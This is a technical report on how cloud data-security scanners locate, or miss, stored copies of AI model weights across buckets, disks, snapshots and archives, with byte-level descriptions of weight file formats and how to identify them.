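Defender's disk scan starts from a list of machines and, according to Microsoft, covers only those that are switched on. It would miss copy C, because no machine uses its volume, and the disks of any stopped machines. Trend Micro's vulnerability scanner has a similar restriction in Azure, where Trend Micro lists only disks attached to machines. Zscaler covers Amazon and Azure machines with "their associated disks", which probably excludes unattached disks.

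Netskope lets a customer connect Amazon's storage volumes, called EBS volumes, individually. According to Netskope's *Connecting to EBS Volumes Data Stores*, the customer picks a volume from a list of discovered stores or enters its ID, and must also grant a broad permission, AmazonEC2FullAccess. The product then creates a scanner for that volume and deletes the scanner afterwards. Netskope describes the feature as a way to scan volumes within machines rented from Amazon, so a buyer would have to test whether it works on a detached volume. Even if it does, somebody has to decide to connect a forgotten volume, though a cautious administrator could connect every detached volume on the discovered list. Netskope's "shadow data analysis" function is not available for EBS volumes.

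Proofpoint's *Supported Data Stores* lists EBS volumes without specifying whether they must be attached. Proofpoint's description of how the Normalyze scanner works, however, discusses volumes attached to virtual machines. According to Proofpoint, these machines typically hold much less data than databases, so most customers do not worry about the cost of making new snapshots to scan. That may not be true of machines that run or train large models, since a few saved checkpoints can fill several terabytes.

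Cortex is the best-documented candidate for finding copy C. Palo Alto Networks says Cortex classifies data on Amazon EBS volumes, Azure managed disks and Google persistent disks, and states no requirement that a machine be using them. Palo Alto Networks' *Supported Assets* lists no disk volumes for Prisma Cloud DSPM, the older product that came from Dig Security. A customer who knows only the vendor's name therefore can't tell whether their tool can reach copy C.

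The table compares the stores whose contents five products can classify, according to their vendors' lists.

| Vendor | Product | Buckets | Disk volumes | Shared file systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Macie | Amazon | None | None |
| Palo Alto Networks | Cortex Data Security | Amazon, Azure, Google, Oracle | Amazon, Azure, Google | File shares on the company's own premises |
| Palo Alto Networks | Prisma Cloud DSPM | Amazon, Azure, Google | None listed | Amazon EFS, Azure NetApp Files |
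| Proofpoint | Proofpoint DSPM | Amazon, Azure, Google | Amazon | Azure file shares, Azure NetApp Files |
| Zscaler | Zscaler DSPM | Amazon, Azure, Google | Disks of Amazon and Azure machines | None listed |

### Old snapshots

None of these five lists includes stored snapshots of disk volumes. Disk scanners often use snapshots, but they normally make a new one of an existing volume, which contains only what is on the volume that day. If an engineer cleared the download cache last month, the model will be missing from today's snapshot but still present in a backup from six weeks ago.

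Palo Alto Networks' cost-saving search for orphaned snapshots does not show whether Cortex reads them. The list of assets that Cortex classifies includes snapshots from RDS, Amazon's managed database service, but not snapshots of EBS volumes. Since the company listed database snapshots, it probably left out disk snapshots because Cortex does not classify them. According to a note under the list, Cortex discovers all cloud assets and monitors them for usage and misconfiguration. Copy D would then appear in the inventory as a snapshot of a certain size and date, but not as a model.

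Cortex's permissions may technically allow it to open copy D. They let it start a scanning machine with a volume made from any snapshot in the account, whoever created it, and they let the DSPM scanner decrypt volumes and snapshots. But the scanner needs the same permissions to read the new snapshots it makes itself, so they are weak evidence that it reads old ones.

Upwind, a cloud security company, planned to scan EBS volumes through snapshots "when snapshots are available", which suggests that it would use existing backups. But a tool that reads only the most recent backup of each volume would miss a model deleted before that backup ran.

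Some products built for purposes other than DSPM already scan old snapshots. Elastio's *Using iScan for Cloud and Local Resources* describes a ransomware scanner that accepts EBS snapshots, machine images and backups directly and tags each snapshot as clean or infected. Amazon's threat detection service, GuardDuty, can also scan snapshots for malware. DSPM vendors could presumably do the same but have less reason to. A company that backs up a volume every day and keeps the backups for a month has about 30 snapshots of it, most of them nearly identical, so scanning all 30 in full would add a lot of cost and reveal little more about customer records. Checking every snapshot matters more when looking for model weights, because a model that was on the disk for only a week may be in just seven of the 30.

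A company can still scan an old snapshot by creating a new volume from it and running a disk scanner on that volume. Macie does not read volumes, but AWS suggests moving data stored elsewhere into S3, temporarily or permanently, so that Macie can scan it. This is awkward for model weights because it creates another complete copy of the model in another bucket, which somebody has to remember to delete.

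### Limits on size, file system and encryption

DSPM vendors seldom publish the technical limits of their disk scans, so GuardDuty's malware scanner is a useful comparison. AWS's *Quotas for Malware Protection for Backup* lists a maximum snapshot size of 2 TB, which customers cannot increase. The scanner reads NTFS, FAT and VFAT, which are common on Windows, and XFS, ext2 and ext4, which are common on Linux. Copy D contains only 140 GB of weights, but the limit probably applies to the size of the whole volume. Copy D would then be over the limit if an engineer had rented a 4 TB volume to leave room for several models.

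Microsoft publishes similar limits for Defender's disk scan. The scan does not support the UFS, ReFS or ZFS file systems, and engineers often choose ZFS for large collections of files. It also excludes two of Azure's fastest disk types, Ultra and Premium v2. If any of a machine's disks is of an unsupported type, Defender does not scan the machine at all. An engineer may well choose a fast disk so that a large model loads quickly. Defender would then miss a copy of the weights on the machine's ordinary system disk, even if the fast disk held nothing important.

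Engineers can also combine several disks for speed, splitting files across them. A scanner that mounts each disk separately will find no usable file system or files. To read the files, it has to take snapshots of all the disks, attach them together and reassemble the set. Microsoft lists Oracle ASM and DRBD, two storage formats for multiple disks or servers, among those that Defender does not support.

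Disk encryption causes different problems from bucket encryption because the scanner has to move a copy of the disk. AWS does not let a customer share a snapshot with another account if it is encrypted with the default key that AWS manages for EBS, so an outside scanner first has to re-encrypt the snapshot inside the customer's account. Microsoft requests permissions for this that include creating a new key and re-encrypting from existing ones. In Azure, a customer who encrypts disks with its own keys has to give Defender three more permissions on the vault that stores them. According to AWS's *Supported Amazon EBS volumes for malware scan*, even GuardDuty cannot scan volumes encrypted with the default key in some Regions until the customer changes the default to a key of its own.

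### Storage outside the usual lists

A training cluster, a large group of GPU machines that work on one model, often saves its checkpoints to a parallel file system. This spreads files over many servers so that all the machines can read and write at once. Lustre is a common parallel file system, which AWS also offers as a paid service. None of the five products in the table lists Lustre. Cortex supports file shares that use the SMB and NFS protocols, but Lustre uses its own. Defender reads Azure's file shares only over SMB, a protocol associated with Windows, while the machines that train models nearly always run Linux. The parallel file system may hold the first copy of a checkpoint, so security staff might delete a later copy that a tool found in a bucket without realizing that the first still exists.

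GPU machines also have local disks inside the server. AWS's P5 machines have about 30 TB of local storage, enough for more than 200 copies of the invented company's model. Disk scanning usually starts with a snapshot, which the provider cannot take of a local disk. Palo Alto Networks says this is why Prisma Cloud cannot scan Azure machines with a temporary local system disk. The contents normally disappear when the customer gives up the machine, which reduces the risk, but a company may keep a cluster for a year or more. In a data centre that the company owns, old disks keep their contents until somebody wipes them.

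Many AI companies rent GPUs from specialists such as CoreWeave and Lambda as well as from the big cloud providers. Copies of model weights build up on these specialist clouds as they do elsewhere, but neither Palo Alto Networks nor Zscaler includes a specialist GPU cloud in its list of supported providers. Some of these clouds offer storage that accepts the same commands as Amazon's S3, so an engineer could write a short script to list every large file in it. For finding forgotten copies, that may be more useful than waiting for a DSPM vendor to support the provider.

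Copies in other organizations' accounts raise a legal problem as well as a technical one. A developer may send weights to a cloud company that sells access to the model, a contractor that adapts it, or a customer that insists on running it privately. Cortex can scan several accounts by assuming a role in each, but each account's owner has to create that role. A partner has little reason to let a competitor's or supplier's scanner read its storage. The developer can ask for a written promise of deletion, but it cannot easily check whether the partner's backups still contain the files. If the developer shared a snapshot, the partner may have copied it, and that copy remains after the developer stops sharing the original.

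### Which of the six copies are within reach

In a favourable case, all six copies are stored with Amazon, the scanner has every key it needs, and somebody has enabled it in the right Regions. Copy E is in Deep Archive, and copy F is in an ordinary bucket in the test account.

| Copy | Macie | Cortex |
|---|---|---|
| A, shards in a bucket | Yes | Yes |
| B, deleted shards in the same bucket | No, because it reads only latest versions | Unclear |
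| C, cache on a detached volume | No, because it reads only buckets | Probably |
| D, snapshot of that volume | No, because it reads only buckets | Probably only as an item in the inventory |
| E, checkpoint in archive storage | No, though it counts the object's size | Not until somebody restores it |
| F, compressed model in a test account | Only if somebody connects the account | Only if somebody connects the account |

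If the company has connected the test account, Macie can reach two of the six copies, A and F. Its recall therefore cannot exceed 33 per cent by copies, or 25 per cent by files (29 of 114), even if the later stages of the scan miss nothing. Cortex can probably reach A, C and F, so its limit is 50 per cent by either count. If the account is not connected, Macie's limit by copies falls to one in six and Cortex's to two in six.

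The company can get around these limits with some manual work. It can list the old versions in its buckets to find copy B, turn the snapshot back into a volume to expose copy D, and restore the archive that contains copy E. Restoring the archive would take hours and leave a second 980 GB copy in storage until the restoration expired, so the company would want a reason to suspect that archive before it began.

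## How weight files are laid out

After opening a bucket or disk, a scanner still has to work out what each file is. The quickest way is to check for a file signature, a few fixed bytes, usually at the start, that identify the format. Every PDF, for example, begins with the characters %PDF. The Linux command `file` uses a database of these signatures. *magic(4)*, in the Linux manual pages, describes each entry as a test that compares the bytes at a set position with a known value.

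Safetensors, the most common format for sharing language models, has no signature. A program that checks carefully can still recognise a safetensors file because the file must include a description of its contents. Models keep their weights in arrays of numbers called tensors, and a program that loads them needs each tensor's name, shape and number type. Weight formats differ mainly in where they store this description, and some store it in a separate file.

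### Safetensors

Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models, designed safetensors to replace an older PyTorch format that can run harmful code when somebody loads a file. It gave safetensors to the Linux Foundation in March 2026, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. The specification in Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* divides a file into three parts:

1. The first 8 bytes hold a whole number, N, in little-endian order, which means that the lowest-value byte comes first.
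2. The next N bytes are the header. It is written in JSON, a text format for labelled data, begins with an opening brace and may end with spaces as padding.
3. Everything after that is raw numbers.

The header gives each tensor's type, shape and two offsets. The offsets mark where the tensor's numbers begin and end, counted from the start of the third part. An optional entry called `__metadata__` holds free-form notes.

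A short header from the test code in ai-hwaccel's *Model file format detection*, part of an open-source library for planning AI workloads, is easy to decode by hand:

`{"weight":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[768,768],"data_offsets":[0,1179648]}}`

The text is 71 characters long and each character takes up one byte, so N is 71. In hexadecimal, the base-16 notation that programmers use for bytes, 71 is 47 and an opening brace is 7B. The file therefore begins with these nine bytes:

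`47 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 7B`

The header describes one tensor, called "weight", with 768 rows and 768 columns. F16 means each number takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes.

768 × 768 × 2 = 1,179,648 bytes of numbers

8 + 71 + 1,179,648 = 1,179,727 bytes in the whole file

The first line matches the offsets in the header, and the second predicts the file's exact length. A program can do both calculations after reading 79 bytes, then compare the predicted length with the one in the storage provider's listing.

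The 47 at the start is not a signature, since a header of a different length would produce a different first byte. In a 2023 audit of the format's software, Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, recommended adding a signature and a version number before more people adopted the format. The specification still has neither. A program has to use a structural test instead:

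1. N is greater than zero, no more than 100 MB (the limit in Hugging Face's software) and small enough to fit in the file.
2. Byte 9 is an opening brace.
3. The N bytes of the header are valid JSON.
4. Every entry except `__metadata__` has a type, a shape and a pair of offsets.
5. Each tensor's offsets match its shape and type, the tensors follow one another without gaps, and the last one ends exactly where the file does.

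The first two checks rule out most other files. A number no larger than 100 million fits in four bytes, so the other four bytes of N are always zero, and bytes 5 to 9 of every valid file are `00 00 00 00 7B`. A file of random bytes has about a one in a trillion chance of matching that pattern. Real files are not random, and many formats contain long runs of zeros, so the later checks are still useful.

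The headers are very small. A 70-billion-parameter model of the usual design has about 720 tensors, which would put about 26 in each of the 28 shards of copy A, the one the invented company keeps in a bucket. At roughly 120 bytes per tensor, each shard's header would take up about 3 KB of a 5 GB file.

Small details of the test can make it miss real files. Naghsh Nilchi, in *add safetensors*, wrote such a test for Galaxy, an open-source platform for analysing scientific data. It makes most of the checks above but also requires the header's last byte to be a closing brace, although the specification allows spaces there. Hugging Face's own library pads headers with spaces to a multiple of 8 bytes. It would add one space to the 71-byte header above, and Naghsh Nilchi's code would then reject the file. If header lengths are evenly spread, the code would reject about seven in eight of the files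 the library writes.

The test in ai-hwaccel is looser. It reads only the first 16 KB of a file, and if it cannot parse the JSON, it accepts the file based on N and the brace. When searching for forgotten weights, false positives are better than missed files, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a file that the program rejected. ffdev-info's *Content from Introduction*, a course on writing file signatures, describes the same trade-off between signatures so strict that they miss real examples and signatures so flexible that they produce false identifications.

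Neither program compares the offsets with the length of the file, although a match is the best evidence that a file is safetensors. A file that fails this check may still contain weights. If a download stopped after 4 GB of a 5 GB shard, the file will be too short for its header but will still hold four-fifths of the weights. A file can also be too long. In 2023 Dahlgren and colleagues found that Hugging Face's library accepted files with unrelated data added at the end, which the specification now forbids. A program should therefore report any file that passes the first four checks and mark it as damaged if it fails the fifth.

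### GGUF

A GGUF file is much easier to recognise, because a program can be nearly certain of the format after reading the first 24 bytes. According to ggml's specification, *gguf.md*, these contain the letters GGUF (`47 47 55 46` in hexadecimal), a 4-byte version number, an 8-byte count of tensors and an 8-byte count of the metadata key-value pairs that follow.

Some GGUF files contain only a vocabulary, the list of word pieces that a model uses, so a program can check the tensor count to see whether a file holds weights. The labelled facts must include the model's architecture and can include its name, author, organisation and licence. If the developer who made copy F, the compressed model in the test account, filled in those optional fields, the first few kilobytes would show whose model it is. Tools such as GGUF Parser can read these facts from a remote file in small pieces, without downloading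 the other 40 GB.

Signature databases have only recently begun to cover model weight formats. The UK National Archives runs PRONOM, a public registry of file formats that archivists use to identify old files. PRONOM's *Release V123* (2026) added GGUF in June, almost three years after the format appeared, and *Release V125* (2026) added NumPy's array format in September. Neither release added safetensors. PRONOM has a separate signature for each GGUF version. Its entry for version 2, *GGML Universal File (GGUF)* (2026), lists `47 47 55 46 02 00 00 00`, so a tool that copied only that entry would miss files in version 3, the current one.

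GGUF replaced three older formats called GGML, GGMF and GGJT. Each has its own signature, according to *gguf rs*, the documentation for gguf-rs, a program that reads all of them. A search for the GGUF signature alone would miss a model compressed in early 2023, and a copy that old is more likely than most to have been forgotten.

### PyTorch files

PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, normally saves them with the command `torch.save`. Since version 1.6, released in 2020, that command has written an uncompressed zip archive, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026). The archive contains a description called `data.pkl`, a folder called `data` that holds the numbers, and a few small files.

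Every ordinary zip archive begins with `50 4B 03 04`, including Word documents, Excel spreadsheets, Java programs and Android apps, which are all zip archives with particular contents. The code in PyTorch's *serialization.py* checks only those four bytes to decide how to load a file. This is safe because people seldom use PyTorch to load other kinds of zip archive, but a scanner has to check files of every kind. The ai-hwaccel test labels every zip archive a PyTorch model, so it would raise thousands of false alarms on an office file server.

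A better test is to look inside the archive for `data.pkl` and the `data` folder. Archivists do the same for other formats built on zip, and ffdev-info's *Advanced PRONOM* calls such rules container signatures. The test takes little computation for PyTorch files because a zip archive stores the name of its first file 30 bytes from the start, and in a PyTorch archive that file is normally `data.pkl`, inside a folder.

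The ending `.pkl` stands for pickle, Python's built-in way of saving almost any object. Pickles can contain instructions that Python carries out when it loads them, so a scanner should never load an unknown file to identify it, but it can safely list the instructions without running them. Most pickles begin with the byte `80` and a version number, which is too little to identify a model because Python programs also use pickles for many things unrelated to AI.

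PyTorch files from before version 1.6 are pickles rather than zip archives, but they are easier to identify than other pickles. PyTorch defines a constant, `0x1950a86a20f9469cfc6c`, which the old save command wrote first. Pickle stores the number in little-endian order after a short prefix, so these files normally begin with:

`80 02 8A 0A 6C FC 9C 46 F9 20 6A A8 50 19`

A PyTorch file can also contain more than its author meant to save. In an example from PyTorch, a user saves the first 5 numbers of a 999-number array, and the file contains all 999. PyTorch saves the whole block of memory that the 5 numbers belong to unless the user copies them out first. An engineer who saves a small slice of a layer for a test may therefore leave a copy of the whole layer in the file.

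### HDF5, NumPy and ONNX

HDF5 is a general format for scientific data that some AI software, notably Keras, has used for weights. Its 8-byte signature, `89 48 44 46 0D 0A 1A 0A`, isn't always at the start of the file, because other data may come first. HDF Group's *HDF5 File Format Specification Version 3.0* lists the byte offsets to check, which are 0, 512, 1024, 2048 and so on, doubling each time. HDF5 software can also split one logical file into several real ones, and in one arrangement the raw numbers go into a separate file, which would have no signature. Finding the signature doesn't show that a file holds model weights, since weather records and microscope images use HDF5 too. A program has to read the names of the datasets inside to see whether they look like the layers of a model.

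The `.npy` format of NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, has a similar weakness. Its files begin with the byte `93` and the letters NUMPY, followed by a short header with the array's type and shape. According to NumPy, a program can work out the size of the data from the type and shape. This makes a structural test as reliable as the one for safetensors, but the test shows only that the file contains an array, which could be a table of temperatures rather than model weights. A `.npz` file is a zip archive of several `.npy` files. According to Hugging Face, `.npz` does not support bfloat16, the 2-byte number type that most large language models use, so engineers have to convert those models before saving them as `.npz` files.

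ONNX is a format for moving models between different AI programs. It uses Protocol Buffers, Google's general format for structured data, which has no signature. An ONNX file usually begins with the byte `08` and a small version number. The ai-hwaccel test requires that byte, a version from 1 to 20 and a plausible third byte. About one random file in 9,000 would pass:

1/256 × 20/256 × (3/8 × 31/32) ≈ 1/9,000

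In a company with 100 million files of random bytes, that would mean about 11,000 false alarms. The true figure could be higher or lower, since other Protocol Buffers files also often begin with `08`. A program can reduce false alarms by parsing the whole message and looking for the parts a model must have.

Large ONNX models are even harder to identify. Protocol Buffers limits a file to 2 GB, so engineers put a larger model's weights in a separate file, as mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* (2024) explains. The `.onnx` file then contains only the model's description. The separate file may be 140 GB of numbers with no header or signature, so a program that finds it alone can identify it only from the numbers themselves. The safetensors layout is compatible with ONNX, according to the same article, so engineers can store the weights in a safetensors file, which the structural test can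 identify.

### What a large training run saves

A finished model is usually stored as a set of shards. In copy A, these would have names like `model-00001-of-00028.safetensors`, and each would be a complete safetensors file with its own header. A small index file lists which shard holds each tensor, so a program that finds the index can check whether all 28 shards are present. GGUF models can also be split into numbered shards, although the format was designed for single files.

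Training runs save their state differently, because hundreds of machines may hold different parts of the model and collecting everything in one place would be slow. With PyTorch's distributed checkpoints, each GPU's process writes its own part to files such as `__0_0.distcp`. If 512 processes saved the 980 GB checkpoint in copy E, each would write about 1.9 GB. The `.metadata` file records which parts of which tensors are in which file. Linux programs commonly hide files whose names begin with a dot, so a person or a script can easily miss it when copying or listing a checkpoint. A `.distcp` file usually consists of many small saved items placed end to end. Each item may be a zip archive, and a program designed to read a single archive will probably find only the last one.

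Optimizer files are easy to dismiss by mistake, because their name suggests working notes rather than a model. But training software often keeps the more precise 4-byte version of the weights with the optimizer's data. In copy E that version comes to 280 GB:

70 billion × 4 bytes = 280 GB

DeepSpeed, a training library from Microsoft, stores optimizer states in files whose names end in `optim_states.pt`. In its most memory-saving mode, these files may hold the only full-precision weights in the checkpoint. DeepSpeed also puts a script called `zero_to_fp32.py` in the checkpoint folder, which rebuilds the model from the pieces. Searching for that filename would find many forgotten DeepSpeed checkpoints.

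Teams that use Google's JAX instead of PyTorch often save their models as array stores. In one common format, Zarr, each tensor is a folder. A small JSON file in the folder gives the tensor's shape, its type and the size of the pieces, and the numbers are in many other files with names like `0.0` and `0.1`. At 4 MB a piece, a 140 GB model would take up 35,000 files:

140,000 MB ÷ 4 MB = 35,000

The software usually compresses the pieces, so scanning one reveals at most the signature of a compression program. A newer layout packs the pieces into database files with long random names. In both cases the evidence is in the folder as a whole, so checking each file separately reveals almost nothing.

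After training, engineers may compile a model into an inference engine, a version tuned to run fast on a particular kind of chip. Nvidia's TensorRT writes engine files that usually end in `.engine` or `.plan`, and Nvidia does not publish their layout. Palo Alto Networks' *supported model formats* lists other chip makers' formats, including Huawei's OM, Rockchip's RKNN and Intel's OpenVINO. OpenVINO stores the model's description in an XML text file and its weights in a `.bin` file. An engine generally works only on the kind of chip it was compiled for, but it contains the weights, so a thief who can rent that kind of chip can run the model.

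The table compares these formats. A strong structural test is one that a file of another kind would hardly ever pass.

| Format | Usual extension | Signature | Strength of the structural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | .safetensors | None | Strong |
| GGUF | .gguf | `47 47 55 46` | Strong |
| PyTorch, since version 1.6 | .pt, .pth, .bin | `50 4B 03 04`, as in any zip archive | Strong inside the archive, weak from the first bytes |
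| PyTorch, older | .pt, .pth, .bin | `80 02 8A 0A` and a fixed 10-byte number | Strong |
| Other Python pickles | .pkl | Usually `80` and a version number | Weak |
| HDF5 | .h5, .hdf5 | `89 48 44 46 0D 0A 1A 0A`, not always at the start | Strong for HDF5, weaker for weights |
| NumPy | .npy | `93 4E 55 4D 50 59` | Strong for an array, weak for weights |
| ONNX | .onnx | None, but usually starts with `08` | Moderate for the whole file, weak from the first bytes |
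| Separate weights for ONNX or OpenVINO | .bin, .data or none | None | None without the description file |
| PyTorch distributed checkpoint | .distcp | Often that of a zip archive | Weak alone, strong with `.metadata` |
| Zarr array store | None | None, or that of a compression program | None for one piece, strong for the folder |
| Compiled engine | .engine, .plan, .om, .rknn | Varies | Depends on what the maker has published |

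### Why file names are unreliable

A scanner could skip most of this work for copy A by checking only the file names. But engineers and their programs name files for their own convenience, so a file's name may not indicate that it contains model weights.

Of the common file extensions, `.bin` is the worst for identifying model weights because it just means "binary". For years, the usual name for a model's weights on Hugging Face was `pytorch_model.bin`. OpenVINO uses the same extension for a different layout, and printer firmware, game data and disk images use it too. A rule that reports every `.bin` file will give security staff too many false alarms, but one that ignores them will miss many older models. NumPy recommends its usual extensions but does not require them, and PyTorch describes `.pt` and `.pth` as a convention.

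Even a detailed naming rule does not help much. GGUF's convention puts the model's name, size, version and compression method in the file name, but ggml warns that programs cannot always parse real names. One of the specification's examples, `Hermes-2-Pro-Llama-3-8B-F16.gguf`, fails the specification's own pattern for checking names because it has no version number.

Download caches often omit the filename ending. Hugging Face's software normally stores each large file of a downloaded model in a folder called `blobs`, under a 64-character hash used to check whether the file is already there. A second folder, `snapshots`, contains the readable names, such as `model-00001-of-00028.safetensors`, but these are only tiny links to the blobs. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, also stores its GGUF files under hashes without the `.gguf` ending.

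Copy C, the cache on the detached volume, has this layout. A scanner that relies on file names will find 28 links of a few dozen bytes each, with names that suggest model weights, and 28 large files with meaningless names. Many scanners ignore links because they can form loops or make a program read the same file twice. Such a scanner would never connect the names with the contents. However, the blobs are still ordinary safetensors files, and each would pass the structural test.

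Each blob's name is a hash, and Hugging Face publishes the same kind of hash for the large files on its website, so a company can look up the name to see whether the file is from a public model. If there is no match, the file may be private and is worth investigating.

Archives also hide the names of the files inside them. A tar archive like copy E stores each file's name and size in a 512-byte block before the file. If the archive is uncompressed and the storage allows reading from any position, a program can list a 980 GB archive quickly by reading each block and skipping the file after it. But the archive's own name may be something like `backup-march.tar`, and a program that reads only the beginning will find only the name of the first file, which could be a settings file or a log.

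Container images combine several of these problems. A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run, and engineers sometimes include the model's weights so they have only one thing to deploy. The image consists of layers, each normally a tar archive compressed with gzip. A program can skip through a plain tar archive but not a gzip file, so to find a model near the end it has to decompress everything before it. Layers are also stored under hashes. Distribution, a widely used open-source program for storing images, can keep them in an S3 bucket, where each layer is a file called `data` in a folder named with a hash.

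Each layer of a container image records only the changes from the one below. If an engineer copies a model into an image, converts it to another format and deletes the original in a later step, the deletion is recorded in a new layer and the original stays in the old one. Someone who starts the container and lists its files will see only the converted model, but anyone who can download the image can unpack the older layer and get the original weights.

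## How classifiers decide what a file is

A program can identify most weight files from their first few kilobytes, but DSPM tools seldom look there for signs of model weights. A classifier in one of these tools decides what type each file is and whether its text is sensitive. The type matters mainly because it determines how to extract the text. PDFs and spreadsheets need different programs, and a scanned letter needs software that recognises printed characters. The tool then searches the text and reports the file if any of it matches a rule.

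A tool that doesn't recognise a weight file's type will usually skip the file. Even if it recognises the type, it will find almost no text to search, so it will report nothing unless its maker has decided that the type alone is worth reporting.

### Why searches for personal data find nothing in weights

Netskope judges whether text is sensitive by combining evidence such as keywords, dictionaries, file names, checksums and regular expressions. A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern for text, such as "16 digits in a row". A checksum is an arithmetic test that real card numbers pass and nine in ten random numbers fail. Netskope's product has between 3,000 and 4,000 built-in data types, from blood pressure readings to Indian voter cards, and all of them depend on characters that a person could read.

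The numbers in a weight file are not stored as readable characters. If a scanner treats the bytes as text anyway, it sees something close to random symbols. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are digits, so the chance that 16 random bytes in a row are all digits is:

(10 ÷ 256)¹⁶ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²³

Copy A, the invented company's 28 shards in a bucket, has about 140 billion positions where such a run could start. The expected number of false card numbers in the whole model is about 4 trillionths, before the checksum rules any out. Real weights are not perfectly random, but no reasonable correction for that would bring the figure near one.

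Short patterns do appear by chance. The four letters of "Anna" would appear about 33 times in 140 GB of random bytes. Tools filter out chance matches by requiring a whole word or supporting words nearby, so they normally won't report these either.

A language model may have memorised real names and telephone numbers from its training data, and may output them when prompted. But many weights jointly encode these details, which do not appear as text anywhere in the file, so a privacy scan can miss them.

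GGUF files are a partial exception because they usually include the model's vocabulary, which often contains common first names. If a scanner read copy F, the compressed model in the test account, as text, it might report a list of names, and anyone who investigated would discover the model by accident.

### What a custom pattern could match

Most DSPM tools let customers add patterns of their own, and a safetensors file offers an easy target because its header is plain text. The header's codes for number types come from a short list that includes BOOL, F4 and F8_E5M2, as onnx-safetensors' *Source code for onnx_safetensors._safetensors_io* shows. The label for the offsets is even more distinctive, and this regex would match it:

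`"data_offsets":\[\d+,\d+\]`

The pattern matches the label followed by two whole numbers in square brackets. Each shard of copy A would match about 26 times, once for each tensor. Ordinary business documents would almost never match. Some source code would, including the test code that contains the short header decoded earlier, but a source file is a few kilobytes and a shard is 5 GB, so a person could easily tell them apart by size.

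Other formats also contain text that identifies them. A GGUF file that holds a model must include the label `general.architecture`. An ordinary PyTorch file contains the name of the function that rebuilds its tensors, `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, and the name stays readable because PyTorch doesn't compress the archive.

These patterns work only if the tool opens the file and reads the right part of it. Macie allows custom patterns, but they work only on the file formats that its built-in ones support. An administrator could run the `data_offsets` pattern in Macie on the bucket that holds copy A and get no matches, because Macie would never open the shards.

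### Google's group for AI models

Google's Sensitive Data Protection has the fullest public documentation of how a scanner treats weight files. It scans storage in two ways. Discovery runs continuously across a project or a whole organisation and profiles each bucket. Inspection is a closer search that a customer sets up for chosen data.

Discovery sorts the files in a bucket into ten groups, which Google calls clusters. One is "AI Models". Google Cloud's *Supported file types and scanning modes* lists 29 file extensions for it, including safetensors, gguf, onnx, ckpt, pt and pth, as well as ggml, ggmf and ggjt, the formats that GGUF replaced. The list is marked "Not scanned at this time".

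The group for AI models is fairly new. *Announcing expanded Sensitive Data Protection for Cloud Storage* (Park and Ellis, 2024) announced discovery for Google's buckets in July 2024. Google Cloud's *Resource*, an early technical reference for the profiles, lists nine groups, none of them for AI models. Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Loss Prevention (DLP) V2 API*, last updated in October 2025, includes it as a tenth. Google warns that files may move between groups and that discovery may later scan types it now skips.

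The accuracy of a group based on extensions depends on the file names. The table shows which groups typical files from a model's development and use would fall into under Google's published lists.

| File | Group | Does discovery scan the contents? |
|---|---|---|
| `model-00001-of-00028.safetensors` | AI Models | No |
| A compressed model ending in `.gguf` | AI Models | No |
| `pytorch_model.bin` | Executables | No |
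| `__0_0.distcp`, part of a PyTorch distributed checkpoint | Unknown | No |
| A cached shard named only by its hash | Unknown | No |
| A compiled model ending in `.engine` | Unknown | No |
| `backup-march.tar` | Archives | Yes, if the files inside are of a type it scans |
| `model.safetensors.index.json`, the index to a set of shards | Text | Yes |

The `.bin` rule is the most damaging of these because it groups many older language models with Windows programs and phone apps. The AI list also includes `.h5` but not `.hdf5`, although both are extensions for the HDF5 format.

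The "AI Models" group also includes files that are not weights. The extension `.nc` is usually used for climate and ocean data, `.tfrecords` for training data, and `.prompt` for written instructions to a model. A weather company that has never trained a model could therefore have thousands of files in this group.

Google Cloud states in its description of the profiles that it can derive a file's extension "from the file name or the file content", so it may sometimes identify a file without relying on its name. If it does this for safetensors, it might put a cached shard named by its hash in the right group. But Google defines the "Unknown" group to include files that lack extensions, and its inspection service scans a table of data as plain text if the file's name ends in `.txt`. A customer can check this by putting a small safetensors file with no extension in a test bucket and reading the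 profile.

### What the bucket profile shows

Suppose the company had put copy A alone in a Google bucket. The profile's entry for AI Models would list "safetensors" as an extension that discovery had detected, but its list of scanned extensions would be empty. The entry's sensitivity score and risk level would both be low, because Google assigns the lowest value to any group in which it has scanned nothing.

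Security staff who sort their buckets by risk would therefore find the company's most valuable data near the bottom. To identify it, they have to know to ignore the score and read the list of file extensions in the bucket's profile.

A company can search the profiles of all its buckets at once for file extensions in the AI Models group. Each profile also records when somebody last changed the bucket and how widely it is shared. Forgotten copies are most likely to be in the buckets that have gone longest without a change, and sorting the results by date would put those first.

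The profile has a field that is true if a group contains no files. If a bucket has more files than discovery could list, Google leaves the field false even if discovery saw no files of that type. An administrator who sees "false" next to an empty list of extensions therefore cannot tell from this whether the bucket holds a model.

The entry for each group has no field for the number or size of the files. A 20 KB test file and a complete 140 GB model would produce the same entry, so somebody has to list the bucket's contents to tell them apart.

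### How inspection treats a file it does not recognise

Inspection has its own list of supported file types, which doesn't include AI models. Google treats any unlisted type as binary, so the service converts the bytes to text as best it can and searches the result. Google warns that this lowers the quality of detection, but that makes no difference when searching a weight file for names and card numbers, because it contains none.

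This crude method suits the company's custom pattern. The header of a safetensors file is already plain text, so it should survive the conversion, and a search for `data_offsets` should then match. The file's name should not matter, even if it is a hash or ends in `.bin`, as long as the job reads the start of the file. The conversion should also extract the readable parts of an uncompressed tar archive, but it would not recover them from a compressed one.

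A company could therefore use discovery to narrow thousands of buckets down to those with files in the categories AI Models, Executables or Unknown, then use inspection to search those buckets with the custom patterns. Google does not describe this use, so the company would have to test it on known weight files first.

Google explains how customers with many files that the service doesn't recognise can exclude them from inspection by name. An administrator who did this would probably exclude model weights, although the advice is sensible for a privacy scan, where inspecting these files costs money and finds little.

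### Macie's count of files it cannot read

Macie reads far fewer formats than Google's service. It supports two formats for large data tables, four archive extensions, PDF, Word and Excel files, email, and many kinds of plain text. It doesn't try to read anything else.

According to AWS's *Reviewing your S3 bucket inventory in Macie*, each bucket's details show the number and total size of the objects Macie skipped because of their storage class or file type, with separate figures for each cause. Copy A would be counted under file type, and copy E, the training checkpoint in archive storage, under storage class.

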